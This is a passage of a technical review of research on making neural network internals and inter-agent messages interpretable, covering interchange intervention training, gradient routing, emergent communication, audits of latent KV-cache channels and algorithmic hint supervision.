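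The comparison also needs an algorithm that people understand. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a set of units in the network, and changing those units affects the output in the same way as changing the variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to separate faithful explanations of a network from "just-so" stories, and extends it to features spread over overlapping sets of units.

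The 2021 paper only tested finished networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a loss, a method they call interchange intervention training. Suppose a network should add three numbers by computing (a + b) + c, and the engineers have assigned some of its units to a + b. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and save the values of the assigned units.
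2. Run it on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the assigned units with the saved values before the later layers use them.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It takes a + b = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, so its output is 12.
4. Penalise the difference between the network's output and 12, and adjust the weights.

A wrong output of 6, the ordinary answer for the base, suggests that the later layers don't use the assigned units. A wrong output of 15, the ordinary answer for the source, suggests that those units carry the whole sum. If the units carried only a, and b reached the output by another route, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

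Written as a formula, the loss is

L_swap = Σ ℓ(A(x, x′), N(x, x′))

The sum runs over pairs of a base x and a source x′. A is the algorithm's output after the swap, N is the network's, and ℓ measures the mismatch. If the base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing and the term is the ordinary task error. Gradients flow back into both runs, so the weights below the swapped units receive two updates, one from computing the base and one from computing the source.

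A concept loss trains a unit to take a specified value. The loss described here compares only final outputs, so the assigned units can represent a value such as 9 in any code that the later layers can use. It grounds what the units do, but anyone who wants to read them must still work out the code.

The loss can also penalise leakage that affects the output. For example, the base image might show a pedestrian on a dry road and the source image a pedestrian on a wet one. Copying the pedestrian unit from source to base should leave the braking at 6 metres per second squared, because both images show a pedestrian and the base road is dry. A controller that reads wetness from the unit's decimals would brake at 4, and the loss would count the difference as an error.

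A network can answer every input correctly and still fail such tests. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are true. It has two hidden units, one assigned to each input, and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1. But each unit also picks up a little of the other input. When the base has only its second input true and the source has both true, the first unit copied from the source is 0.50 and the base's second unit is also 0.50. Their sum does not exceed 1, so the network answers "false", while the algorithm, which now has two true inputs, answers "true". The network failed 6 of the 32 possible swaps. A single training step on one of them fixed all six without changing the network's answers when nothing was swapped.

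### What the swaps achieved

The largest gains came in a puzzle made of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: top right for 0 to 3, bottom left for 4 to 6, and bottom right for 7 to 9. The training images left out certain digits in each position, for example 1, 2 and 3 at the top right. The test measured whether networks could solve puzzles containing the missing combinations.

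| Training | Correct answers | Swaps that match the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Side heads that predict each digit | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| New images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Internal swaps within one position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Internal swaps across positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Internal swaps across positions, plus side heads | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The test score did not improve with digit labels alone, or with internal swaps that always copied a digit's units back into the same position. The method worked only when it also copied units between positions, which let the network practise with, say, a 2 at the top right. Making new images by swapping digits provides much the same practice. The three-point gap between 90.9% and 93.9% is therefore a fairer estimate of what swapping inside the network added than the gap between 93.9% and zero.

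In a second task, a network had to turn commands about coloured shapes into movements on a grid. Swaps combined with side heads did best on all four tests of new situations. For unseen combinations of size and shape, the network got 74.8% of action sequences exactly right, compared with 39.5% with side heads alone. It got only 14.7% right when the target lay in a direction it had never had to travel, and 25.8% when the route was longer than any in training.

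A language task gives the clearest evidence that a network can answer correctly without performing the intended computation. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The intended algorithm first compares the two verb phrases. Training on extra sentences made by exchanging verb phrases gave almost perfect answers, but when the team swapped internal activations, the network's answers very rarely matched the algorithm's. Interchange training brought both accuracy and agreement with the algorithm close to 100%, provided the team assigned the comparison to the sixth layer or later.

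The choice of units also matters in the other tasks. In the digit puzzle, the method failed when the team assigned the digits to layers near the output. Engineers therefore need to know the algorithm and find a suitable place for it in the network.

*CAuSE* (2025) generates written explanations of classifiers that combine several kinds of input. It uses the same kind of loss to make one network's responses to swaps match another's.

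### What a zero loss guarantees

If L_swap is zero, the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs in the sum. No term can be negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero, and ℓ is zero only when the two outputs agree.

The guarantee covers only the pairs in the sum. For three single-digit numbers there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so a computer could check them all. For photographs, training and testing can use only a sample of the pairs, and a zero loss on the sample proves nothing about the others. Results on other pairs can be much worse. In the digit puzzle, the network that trained on swaps within one position matched the algorithm on 99.5% of swaps from the training data but only 16.9% of those from the test data.

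Even a sum over all possible inputs would give only a limited guarantee. It covers only values that the network produces for some input, so it may not cover a value that an engineer enters by hand. Geiger and colleagues also define the loss for one variable at a time, so it doesn't determine what happens when someone swaps two together. The assigned units may also hold extra information, such as c, as long as it doesn't affect the output.

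In practice the loss rarely reaches zero, but a network can match the algorithm anyway. The tiny network did so on all 32 swaps while its loss was still positive. Researchers therefore report the percentage of swaps that match.

Many swaps put a network into a state that no single input could produce. Verghese and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar states make true corrections harmful. Interchange training trains the later layers on these states, so it might make a network safer to correct by hand, though these experiments didn't test that.

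### An application to blood glucose

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used the method to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The algorithm was a simulator of how the body handles glucose and insulin, which the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The network had 13 modules, one for each of the simulator's variables, and its connections copied the simulator's structure.

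The simulator contains feedback loops, which the method couldn't handle once the team had compressed each prediction into a single step, so Esponera and Cinà removed the terms that caused the loops. With the amended simulator, interchange training gave lower average errors than standard training at all four prediction times. The mean squared error fell by 96 (mg/dL)² at 60 minutes and by 128 (mg/dL)² at 120 minutes.

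The evidence is preliminary. All the patients were simulated, including the 30 in the test set, and the team had too few results to test whether the differences were statistically significant. Removing the feedback also changed the glucose values that the network had to predict. With the original simulator, none of the four designs improved on every measure at every time, and earlier methods had lower reported errors, though on different patients.

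The swap loss fell during training but did not reach zero. Because each swap concerns one variable, the researchers could see which variables still had a mismatch. It was largest for glucose in the blood plasma, in the slower tissues and under the skin. An engineer could use this to decide which parts of a network to trust less. But the method can't detect errors in the simulator, and would train the network to reproduce them.

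### Choosing which part of the network learns

Labels can also control where a network stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the network's computation unchanged and alters only the gradients. At chosen points, it multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example, where 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. Engineers could, for instance, let images of pedestrians update only ten chosen units of the camera module's message. Those units would have no target values, but they would be the only ones in the message that could learn from these images.

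In the simplest experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. The team routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of this code and 5 to 9 to the second half, and added a penalty that pushed all 32 numbers towards zero. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same picture every time, so the second half held little information about those digits.

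They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", gradients in layers 6 to 18 could pass through only one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, "California" was the word most closely tied to that number, and increasing the number made the model write about California. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento were also strongly tied to it, although the team had not restricted the gradients for those words.

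Cloud and colleagues call this spread *absorption*. They attribute it to the chosen units becoming useful for related examples too, which makes the rest of the network less likely to learn the same thing. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means that the units can come to represent more than the label covers. For example, someone who took the number to mean "California" would misread it on texts where it responds to Texas.

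The main use they propose is removing knowledge. They trained a small model on children's stories, routed words from stories about forests and trees to extra units, and then deleted those units. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, deleting the units reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones did. When all the forest stories were labelled, the removal was hardest to undo after retraining from scratch.

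The drawbacks are clearer in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting the units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary educational texts. After a short repair on ordinary text and brief retraining on two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on ordinary texts. The lasting effect was therefore mostly specific to biology, but it was only about a tenth of the initial effect on the biology texts.

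Routing also worked in a toy game where an agent was supposed to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the reward program could only sometimes detect which one the agent had reached. The team routed what the agent learned from labelled diamonds to one module and what it learned from labelled ghosts to another, then used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of the squares, this did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels.

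In the story experiment, the model became worse at predicting the other stories, and more so as the team routed more data. Results also depended heavily on which examples they routed, which units they chose and how strongly they masked the gradients. Engineers who accept these drawbacks learn where a network handles a topic, which may be enough to monitor or delete it, but they don't get a unit whose value they can read as "yes" or "no".

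## Grounding messages between agents

Separate agents need a code to communicate, just as the camera module and the controller do within one network, and ordinary training rewards any code that works for them. Researchers mostly use a simple guessing game to study how such codes form and how to tie them to human words.

### The referential game

In a referential game, one agent (the sender) sees two images and knows which is the target. It sends one symbol from a fixed list to another agent (the receiver), which sees the images in random order and has to pick the target. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver is right and 0 if it is wrong. The philosopher David Lewis described the original version of this game in 1969. The symbols have no meaning at the start, so the agents could use any of them for any purpose.

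*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a symbol, so the agents learned through reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely if a reward followed it. After training, every pair of agents won at least 99% of its test games.

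One type of sender did this with only two symbols, even when it had 100 available. The symbols seemed to stand roughly for "living" and "non-living", but the sender's choice must also have depended on the image that wasn't the target. If it had depended only on the target, the two images would have had the same symbol at least half the time, and the receiver would have had to guess, winning at most 75% of games. Someone who read a symbol as "living" would not know which of two animals was the target.

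To measure how well the symbols matched human categories such as "weapon" or "mammal", Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then calculated purity, the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group. A sender that used 38 symbols had a purity of 41%, while assigning the same symbols to objects at random would have given about 18%.

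Purity above chance doesn't show that the agents were communicating about categories, because objects in the same category often look alike. In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found that agents trained on this game could also communicate successfully about images of pure noise. Noise images contain no objects to name, so the code must have relied at least partly on visual details that have no everyday description. The two agents had learned to represent images in very similar ways, but their representations didn't capture what kinds of object the images showed.

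Lazaridou and colleagues had tried to discourage codes based on such details by showing the two agents different pictures of the same kinds of object. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. For the sender with 100 available symbols, purity rose from 41% to 45%. But this sender also used more symbols, which raises the purity expected by chance, and its margin over random assignment fell from 23 points to 21. So changing the game did little to make this sender's code match human categories.

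### Adding names to the game

Their other approach added a grounding signal. At each training step, the sender was equally likely to play the game or to name the object in a photograph from a set of 100 names. Both tasks used the same layer to represent images, and each of the 100 symbols in the game corresponded to one of the names. The game did not reward the sender for choosing the right name.

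| | Game only | Game and naming |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 100% | 100% |
| Symbols used | 38 | 88 |
| Purity | 41% | 70% |
| Purity expected by chance | 18% | 33% |

Naming did not reduce success in the game, and the code became much easier to read. About half of the rise in purity would have happened by chance, because more symbols mean smaller groups, but purity above chance still rose from 23 to 37 points.

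A more direct test used the 632 test pairs whose target had one of the 100 names. The sender chose the right symbol in 47% of them, compared with 1% by chance. In the other 53% it used a different symbol, and the receiver still picked the right image. Training the sender to name objects made it more likely to use those names in the game, but didn't guarantee that it would.

The researchers then tested whether people could understand the symbols for images that mostly didn't show any of the named objects. The sender trained on the same naming task but played the game with parts of photographs from another collection. For 298 pairs of images, people saw the word for the sender's symbol and chose the image they thought it was most related to. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They would have scored about the same by understanding a little over a third of the words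 and guessing the rest.

Some successes depended on loose associations. The sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people picked the right image. It used "fence" for a patch of land, and eight out of ten were right. A person choosing between two images can connect "dolphin" with the sea, but someone who read the word in a log would probably think it referred to a dolphin.

### Semantic drift

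Words can also lose their meaning after the agents have learned it. If a sender starts using "dolphin" for anything blue and the receiver adapts, the two agents will keep winning. This shift in meaning is called semantic drift, or language drift. It is a risk whenever reward depends only on the agents' success with each other, because they can both change how they use a word without losing reward.

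In *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents should learn a human-defined language before or after self-play, in which they practise together. They scored each listener on how well it understood a speaker of that language.

The experiments used two games. In the first game, the speaker described an object with six properties, such as colour and shape, and the listener had to reconstruct it. Each property had ten possible values, and the target language had one word for each value. In the second, the listener used an English description to pick one of ten images.

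In both games, training worked best when supervised learning came first and used all the available examples. Lowe and colleagues explain this partly by noting that agents starting from scratch often struggle to find any useful code. The listener does best to ignore the speaker's messages while they are random, and the speaker has no reason to improve while the listener ignores them. The codes such agents do find usually differ a lot from the target language, so they help little in learning it.

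The third reason is that supervision can break a code the agents already share. A small version of the object game had ten words for ten values of a single property, and the researchers had examples for only four of the words. Agents that started with self-play learned to solve the game in a code of their own. Supervision then corrected the four words but left the others unchanged, so some values now had more than one word and the code no longer worked. Agents that learned the four words first kept them during self-play and gave the remaining words to the remaining values.

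Learning from examples before self-play worked better than the reverse order, even when the invented language was unrealistically good. The team created 50 languages with the same structure as the target, differing only in which word stood for which value and in word order. To reach 95% accuracy, a listener trained on these languages and then on examples of the target needed three times as many examples as one trained on agents that had learned from examples first.

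However, supervising agents only at the start is not enough to prevent drift. In the image game, agents that had one supervised phase followed only by self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. When agents alternated, most rounds of self-play lowered performance on the target language, but the next round of supervision more than made up for the loss. Alternating also beat supervised training alone, so self-play was still useful.

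Several other remedies change which parts of the system can drift:

- Freezing the speaker during self-play means that only the listener can adapt. This slightly improved results in the image game. Lowe and colleagues took the idea from work on negotiating agents by Mike Lewis and others (2017), who reported much better negotiation without language drift.
- Training 50 pairs of agents from different random starting points and combining them into one listener clearly beat training a single pair. Keeping all 50 listeners and taking a majority vote worked even better, but costs far more to run.
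- Jason Lee and others (2019) added a task that ties messages to images, and their agents continued to produce messages close to English.

The differences between the alternating schedules were fairly small, and Lowe and colleagues don't know whether the same one would be best in other games.

### Which signals fix meaning

Object names are only one possible grounding signal. To test whether another signal fixes the messages' meanings, suppose the sender swaps its messages for two equally common kinds of image, such as red cars and blue cars, and the receiver adapts. The agents still win just as often. If the auxiliary loss also stays the same, the signal does not determine which message means which kind of car.

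With object names, the loss rises because the names no longer match the labels, and the same is true of descriptions. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe what they saw while they learned to act. In one task, four agents on a grid had to find and catch two prey, but each could see only the squares near it. A hand-written program turned each view into a short description of where any visible prey was, such as "North", and an auxiliary loss trained the agent to produce that description as its message. A second loss trained the agents to interpret descriptions by matching them to the right observations.

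These agents did better than those with invented codes on all five tasks, while sending an average of 1.19 words per message instead of two or four decimal numbers. Learning the descriptions helped even when the agents could not communicate, so part of the gain came from better internal representations. The program's descriptions included only what the designers knew was important for the task, which also gave these agents an advantage. Agents that sent each other their complete raw observations did worse than every version that communicated in the designed language.

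Toquebiau and colleagues also inserted messages by hand. When agents in an empty grid received a message that there was prey to the north, they became more likely to move north. The effect was less clear for "West", because these agents already tended to move west without a message. The words therefore influence what the receiver does, mostly in the expected way.

LangGround, a related method that Huao Li and others introduced in 2024, keeps the message as a vector but penalises its distance from a vector that a language encoder computes for a description of the same view. This should also fix meaning, since exchanging two messages would move both away from their targets, but how well it does so depends on how closely the agents match those targets. Toquebiau and colleagues built their own version of LangGround, and in the prey task its messages formed much less distinct groups for different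 descriptions than their own agents' internal representations did. It generally performed better than the other invented codes, but in a task where two agents had to find matching landmarks it did no better than agents without communication.

They then formed teams from agents that had trained separately. The agents that used words lost only some of their success, but the drop for agents trained with the LangGround-style loss was about as large as for agents with no grounding. This may reflect the researchers' version of the method, which compressed each message into four numbers, so it doesn't establish how well the original works.

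Reconstruction is a weaker signal because it doesn't fix what each message means. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), each agent compresses its view into a message and learns to rebuild its own image features from that message. The loss ensures that messages contain information about the scene, which helps agents that train independently. In a game where two agents had to tell each other what was in their pictures, agents that learned to communicate from reward alone did little better than guessing. But if an agent swaps its messages for red and blue cars, the part that rebuilds the features can learn the new code, and the loss stays the same. Lin and colleagues note that agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things". Each listening agent can learn each speaker's code separately, and a person who wanted to read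 the messages would have to do the same.

A penalty that only makes messages look like natural language doesn't fix meaning either. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, propose one for senders that write sequences of symbols. For an image t, it is

D(t) = Σ q(m|t) · log [q(m|t) / p(m)]

The sum runs over all messages m. The sender uses message m for image t with probability q(m|t), and a language model trained on ordinary text assigns that message the probability p(m). The penalty is high when the sender uses messages that would be unlikely in ordinary text. But p(m) doesn't depend on the image, so if the sender swaps its messages for red and blue cars, the average penalty stays the same. The sender could therefore write fluent English about the wrong things. Havrylov and Titov call this "a weak form of grounding" and suggest image captions as a more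 direct signal.

They also found a reason to train with actual symbols rather than approximations. One of their methods replaced each symbol during training with a blend of several, so that gradients could pass through the sender's choices. The receiver could then learn to use the exact proportions of the blend, which, like the decimals of a concept unit, carried information that the symbols themselves did not. Success fell by up to 20% when the agents had to send single symbols in the test. Their preferred method sends single symbols throughout and uses the blend only to estimate gradients.

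### Vectors between language models

Language-model agents usually send each other text. People can read it, but even a fluent message may omit or misstate the reasons for a decision. Developers have recently begun to replace the text with vectors, and *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods for doing this. Some send embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, and some send hidden states, the vectors that later layers compute. Others send the KV cache, the vectors that a model stores for every word it has processed and uses to produce the next one.

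Sending hidden states instead of text is faster, because the sender doesn't have to write out a message and the receiver doesn't have to process it again. Hidden states can also hold more information. According to Liu, a written token (a word or part of one) can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state has room for more than 40,000. The larger figure is an upper limit, and doesn't show how much useful information the hidden state contains or how much the receiver uses.

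The audits published in 2026 mostly study LatentMAS, a system by Jiaru Zou and others in which several copies of one model work on a problem in turn. Each copy passes its cache to the next, including vectors it produces by feeding its own hidden states back in as input. LatentMAS requires no extra training, so no auxiliary loss ties these vectors to a known meaning. Its developers reported that it was 2.8% more accurate on average than a version that communicates in text, and attributed the gain to the "latent thoughts" in the cache.

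An improvement in accuracy can't establish that the receiver uses the content of the message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. The replacement is as well formed as the original, so any fall in accuracy must come from losing the right content. This test applies the idea of an interchange intervention to a message between agents.

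They first gave the sender facts that the receiver could not know, such as which of four made-up names goes with a made-up word. The receiver then answered a multiple-choice question about these facts, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, as the receiver. It also includes two other systems. KVComm sends the cache from selected layers only, and C2C uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for another.

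| Message the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| A cache from another question | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| A cache with irrelevant facts | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| A cache of zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

LatentMAS can carry specific facts, and the receiver uses them. When the receiver got a cache from another question, it scored below chance because it relied on the wrong facts, and about 64% of its answers matched the ones those facts implied. KVComm passed on some of the information. C2C passed on none that the test could detect, although a cache of zeros still hurt its receiver badly. A receiver can therefore depend on getting a normal-looking message without using its content.

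The results were very different on ordinary test questions, which the receiver could answer alone. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right LatentMAS cache or one from another problem. On medical exam questions, the scores were 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with the wrong one, while a cache of zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. For three sizes of Qwen3, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a benefit of 2.8 points or more from the right content, a margin they took from the developers' claim. They found a 1.5-point benefit for the smallest model on mathematics. For a model from another family, they detected no benefit, but the results were too uncertain to rule one out.

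Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, made a similar comparison and added a condition with no message at all. This lets them divide the overall effect of communication into two parts:

effect of the message = effect of another question's message + benefit of the right content

On school mathematics, the message lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, by 1.0 point overall. A message from another question lowered it by 6.2 points, so the right content added 5.2 points. The overall change alone does not show this effect. On harder competition problems, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15.0 points, but a message from another problem produced more than half of that gain (8.3 points).

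These estimates come from only 40 to 100 questions per test, and both parts have the opposite sign for Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, where a message from another question appeared to add 4.0 points and the right content appeared to subtract 2.3. In Cheng and colleagues' much larger test, the right content made no difference. The division into two parts is more useful than the particular numbers. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver produce a message for itself using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the sender's message was no better for Qwen3-4B than this substitute, so useful content doesn't necessarily show that a second agent is needed.

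A third audit suggests that the vectors can reduce accuracy. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared LatentMAS with a version that gave the last agent all the earlier agents' instructions but none of their vectors. Adding the vectors lowered average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 79.2% to 72.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 81.6% to 64.2% for Qwen3-8B. The losses were largest on programming tasks, where the models often produced invalid code.

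When Yang and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, accuracy returned to about the level without vectors. This is consistent with the 14.7-point loss on medical questions, because Cheng and colleagues zeroed the whole cache, including the parts that held the instructions. For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss in accuracy came from a step that converts hidden states into a form the model can take as input, and removing that step raised accuracy to 81.5%. For Qwen3-4B, removing it made little difference, and accuracy kept falling as the agents produced more vectors. The main comparisons used one random seed, and the results apply to LatentMAS, not to methods that train the channel.

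The same team used probes to examine what the vectors contained. A probe could usually identify whether a science question was about physics, chemistry or biology from the first vector. Narrower topics were harder to detect, and became harder still as the vectors accumulated. For the first agent in the Qwen3-8B system, the score for identifying the narrower topic fell from 47 out of 100 with one vector to 23 with 20 vectors. When the agents wrote text instead, the score rose from 44 to 62 over the same number of steps. The probes were linear, so they may have missed some detail.

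Training can produce a channel that works better when the receiver needs the information. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a method that trains a converter to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed itself. In its developers' own evaluation, the method beat both text and C2C in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 model pairs when the receiver had not seen the context. C2C was built for models that read the same input, which may explain why it did poorly with private facts. Because the converter is trained to match the receiver's own cache, the message is no longer in a code that is arbitrary to the receiver. People still can't read it, because nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers in that cache either.

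## Supervising the steps of an algorithm

Every intermediate value in a textbook algorithm has an exact meaning, unlike the numbers in a language model's cache. Researchers can run the algorithm, record its state after each step, and train a network to reproduce those states as well as the final answer. They call a recorded state a *hint* when they use it as a training target.

Hints contain no annotation errors, and a program can produce as many as the engineers want. Networks can't learn some problems without them. But on the main benchmark for this kind of task, networks have often done better without hints.

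### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A person could find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 by going from left to right and keeping a running result, which would be 1, then 1, then 0, then 1. Each result depends only on the previous result and the next bit.

The task is much harder for a network trained only on final answers, especially if only some of the bits count and it has to learn which. A network that includes one bit too many is right for exactly half of all strings, the same as guessing, so the final answers give gradient descent almost no sign that it is getting closer. If 16 of 32 bits count, there are about 601 million possible selections.

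Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that intermediate targets can remove this difficulty. They consider strings of d random bits, of which an unknown half count. Their intermediate results form a tree instead of a running total. The network first gives the parity of each pair of counting bits, then combines those results in pairs, and continues until one is left. For 32 bits, this makes 15 targets, including the final answer. The theorem has two halves:

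- With the intermediate targets, a simple network can reach any error rate ε above zero, and the number of weight updates it needs is polynomial in d and 1/ε.
- Without them, the error rate will very probably stay above 1/2 − ε unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

For example, if d doubles from 32 to 64, the polynomial d² becomes four times as large, while the exponential 2^d becomes about four billion times as large.

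The targets help because each one depends on only two earlier values. In the proof, the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of values an output depends on, which is d/2 if the network has to produce the answer directly. Combining two values is also simple. If s is the sum of two bits, 2(s − 1)² − 1 equals 1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ.

During training, the network receives the correct earlier results as input (teacher forcing). Afterwards it uses its own results, so mistakes could build up. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. If each of the 15 results is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

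The proof makes some restrictive assumptions. The first half covers a very wide recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time and passes a list of numbers from each position to the next. Training changes only the weights that carry this list forward, and the others keep their random starting values. The second half applies only to gradient descent on all the data at once. Wies and colleagues point out an exception from earlier work, where networks trained on random samples learn parity efficiently from specially constructed starting weights.

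Breaking a solution into logic gates and supervising each gate's output also extends the result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. But labeling every gate requires already having a way to solve the problem.

The same gap appeared in a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer easily learned parity for 32 bits with intermediate targets, but without them its accuracy was still at chance after more than two million training steps. In these experiments the network writes each result into its own input, much as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning (covered in the next section).

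### An earlier experiment

The idea that networks need help with intermediate steps is older than the proof. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) designed a task on which every standard learning method they tested failed to generalise. According to the paper's abstract, each 64 by 64 black-or-white image contained three small shapes, and the network had to decide whether all three were the same. Gülçehre and Bengio suspected that people learn the intermediate concepts for such tasks from other people. They therefore split the network into two parts and supplied information about the shapes at the 11-unit layer between them, which made the task easy.

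*A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) later reported that a plain five-layer network, with 98.5% fewer parameters than the earlier network, had reached 1% error on the same training set without intermediate targets. The task therefore didn't require those targets, which had made up for a weakness in the networks and training methods of 2016. In any experiment where a network fails without hints, a better network might succeed without them.

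### How a network uses hints

Most research on hints uses the dataset from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), which covers 30 classical algorithms. Each example includes the input, the correct output and the states in between, which serve as hints. According to *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023), the hints for quicksort include the algorithm's left and right pointers. The hints for insertion sort include the current order of the numbers and the positions the algorithm is working on.

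The benchmark represents every problem as a graph, which is a set of nodes with connections between them. For sorting, each number is a node. The network then repeats the same step many times:

1. Encoders turn the input and the current hints into vectors.
2. A part called the processor updates each node's vector, using messages from other nodes.
3. Decoders predict the next hints from the new vectors, and the training loss compares these predictions with the recorded state of the algorithm.
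4. The predicted hints become part of the input for the next step, and the processor also keeps its updated vectors.

In training, the program may replace some of the predicted hints with the true ones. After the last step, another decoder reads out the answer. The total loss is

L = L_output + Σ L_hint(t)

where the sum runs over the steps t. This is the weighted sum from the camera module with λ = 1 and one auxiliary loss per step.

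Researchers usually train these networks on problems with up to 16 nodes and test them on problems with 64. They hope that a network that has learned the rule for a single step can apply it as many times as a larger problem needs.

### Better results without hints

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) tested this hope by training three types of processor with and without hints. The table shows their average scores on the test problems, out of 100.

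| Processor | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms where no hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 51.0 | 60.0 | 22 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.3 | 57.0 | 20 of 30 |
| GAT | 44.7 | 49.5 | 16 of 30 |

All three networks did better on average without hints, although for GAT the number of algorithms that improved was close to the number that got worse. The comparison is less clean for PGN, which also uses the hints to decide which nodes exchange messages, so removing them changed the network as well as the loss. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), which extends the benchmark to larger graphs, likewise reports that working without hints "may even be beneficial".

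Some of the low scores came from how the benchmark represents node positions, not from hints. It gives each node's position as a fraction of the total, so positions in a 16-node graph are spread between 0 and 1. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a network performed depth-first search perfectly on such graphs but failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, where the positions only ran from 0 to 0.25.

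They also describe a problem hints could help with. Depth-first search follows one branch of a graph to its end before trying another, while breadth-first search explores outward from the start one layer at a time. On a graph without loops, both produce the same final answer, so training a network only on the answers for such graphs doesn't determine which algorithm it should learn. The intermediate states would distinguish the two algorithms.

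Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, noticed that the usual comparison between networks trained with and without hints is unfair to those without. A network that predicts hints and feeds them back also does an extra round of computation at every step. They kept this loop but removed the hint loss, so the network could learn to use the loop in any way that improved its answers. They also removed the position numbers from tasks whose answers don't depend on them.

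For some tasks, they added a loss that trains the network to represent two inputs alike at every step if their numbers are in the same relative order. Any sorting method that works by comparing numbers takes the same steps on such inputs, such as (3, 9, 5) and (10, 80, 40). The loss therefore gives the network some knowledge about sorting without prescribing a sorting algorithm.

The table compares these networks with two that used hints. Hint-ReLIC, a method by Beatrice Bevilacqua and others, also trains the network to ignore parts of the problem that don't matter for the current step. A dash means Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did not test the added loss on that task.

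| Algorithm | Standard hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints, loop kept | No hints, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.95 | – |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 | – |
| Floyd-Warshall shortest paths | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 | – |

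Trained without hints or the added loss, their network beat the standard hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks. This count includes the same sorting network four times, once for each sorting algorithm. Counting it once gives 11 of 15. Hint-ReLIC still did better than both of their versions on 10 of the 17 tasks with a reported score. The results are evidence against the standard way of using hints, but not against hints in general.

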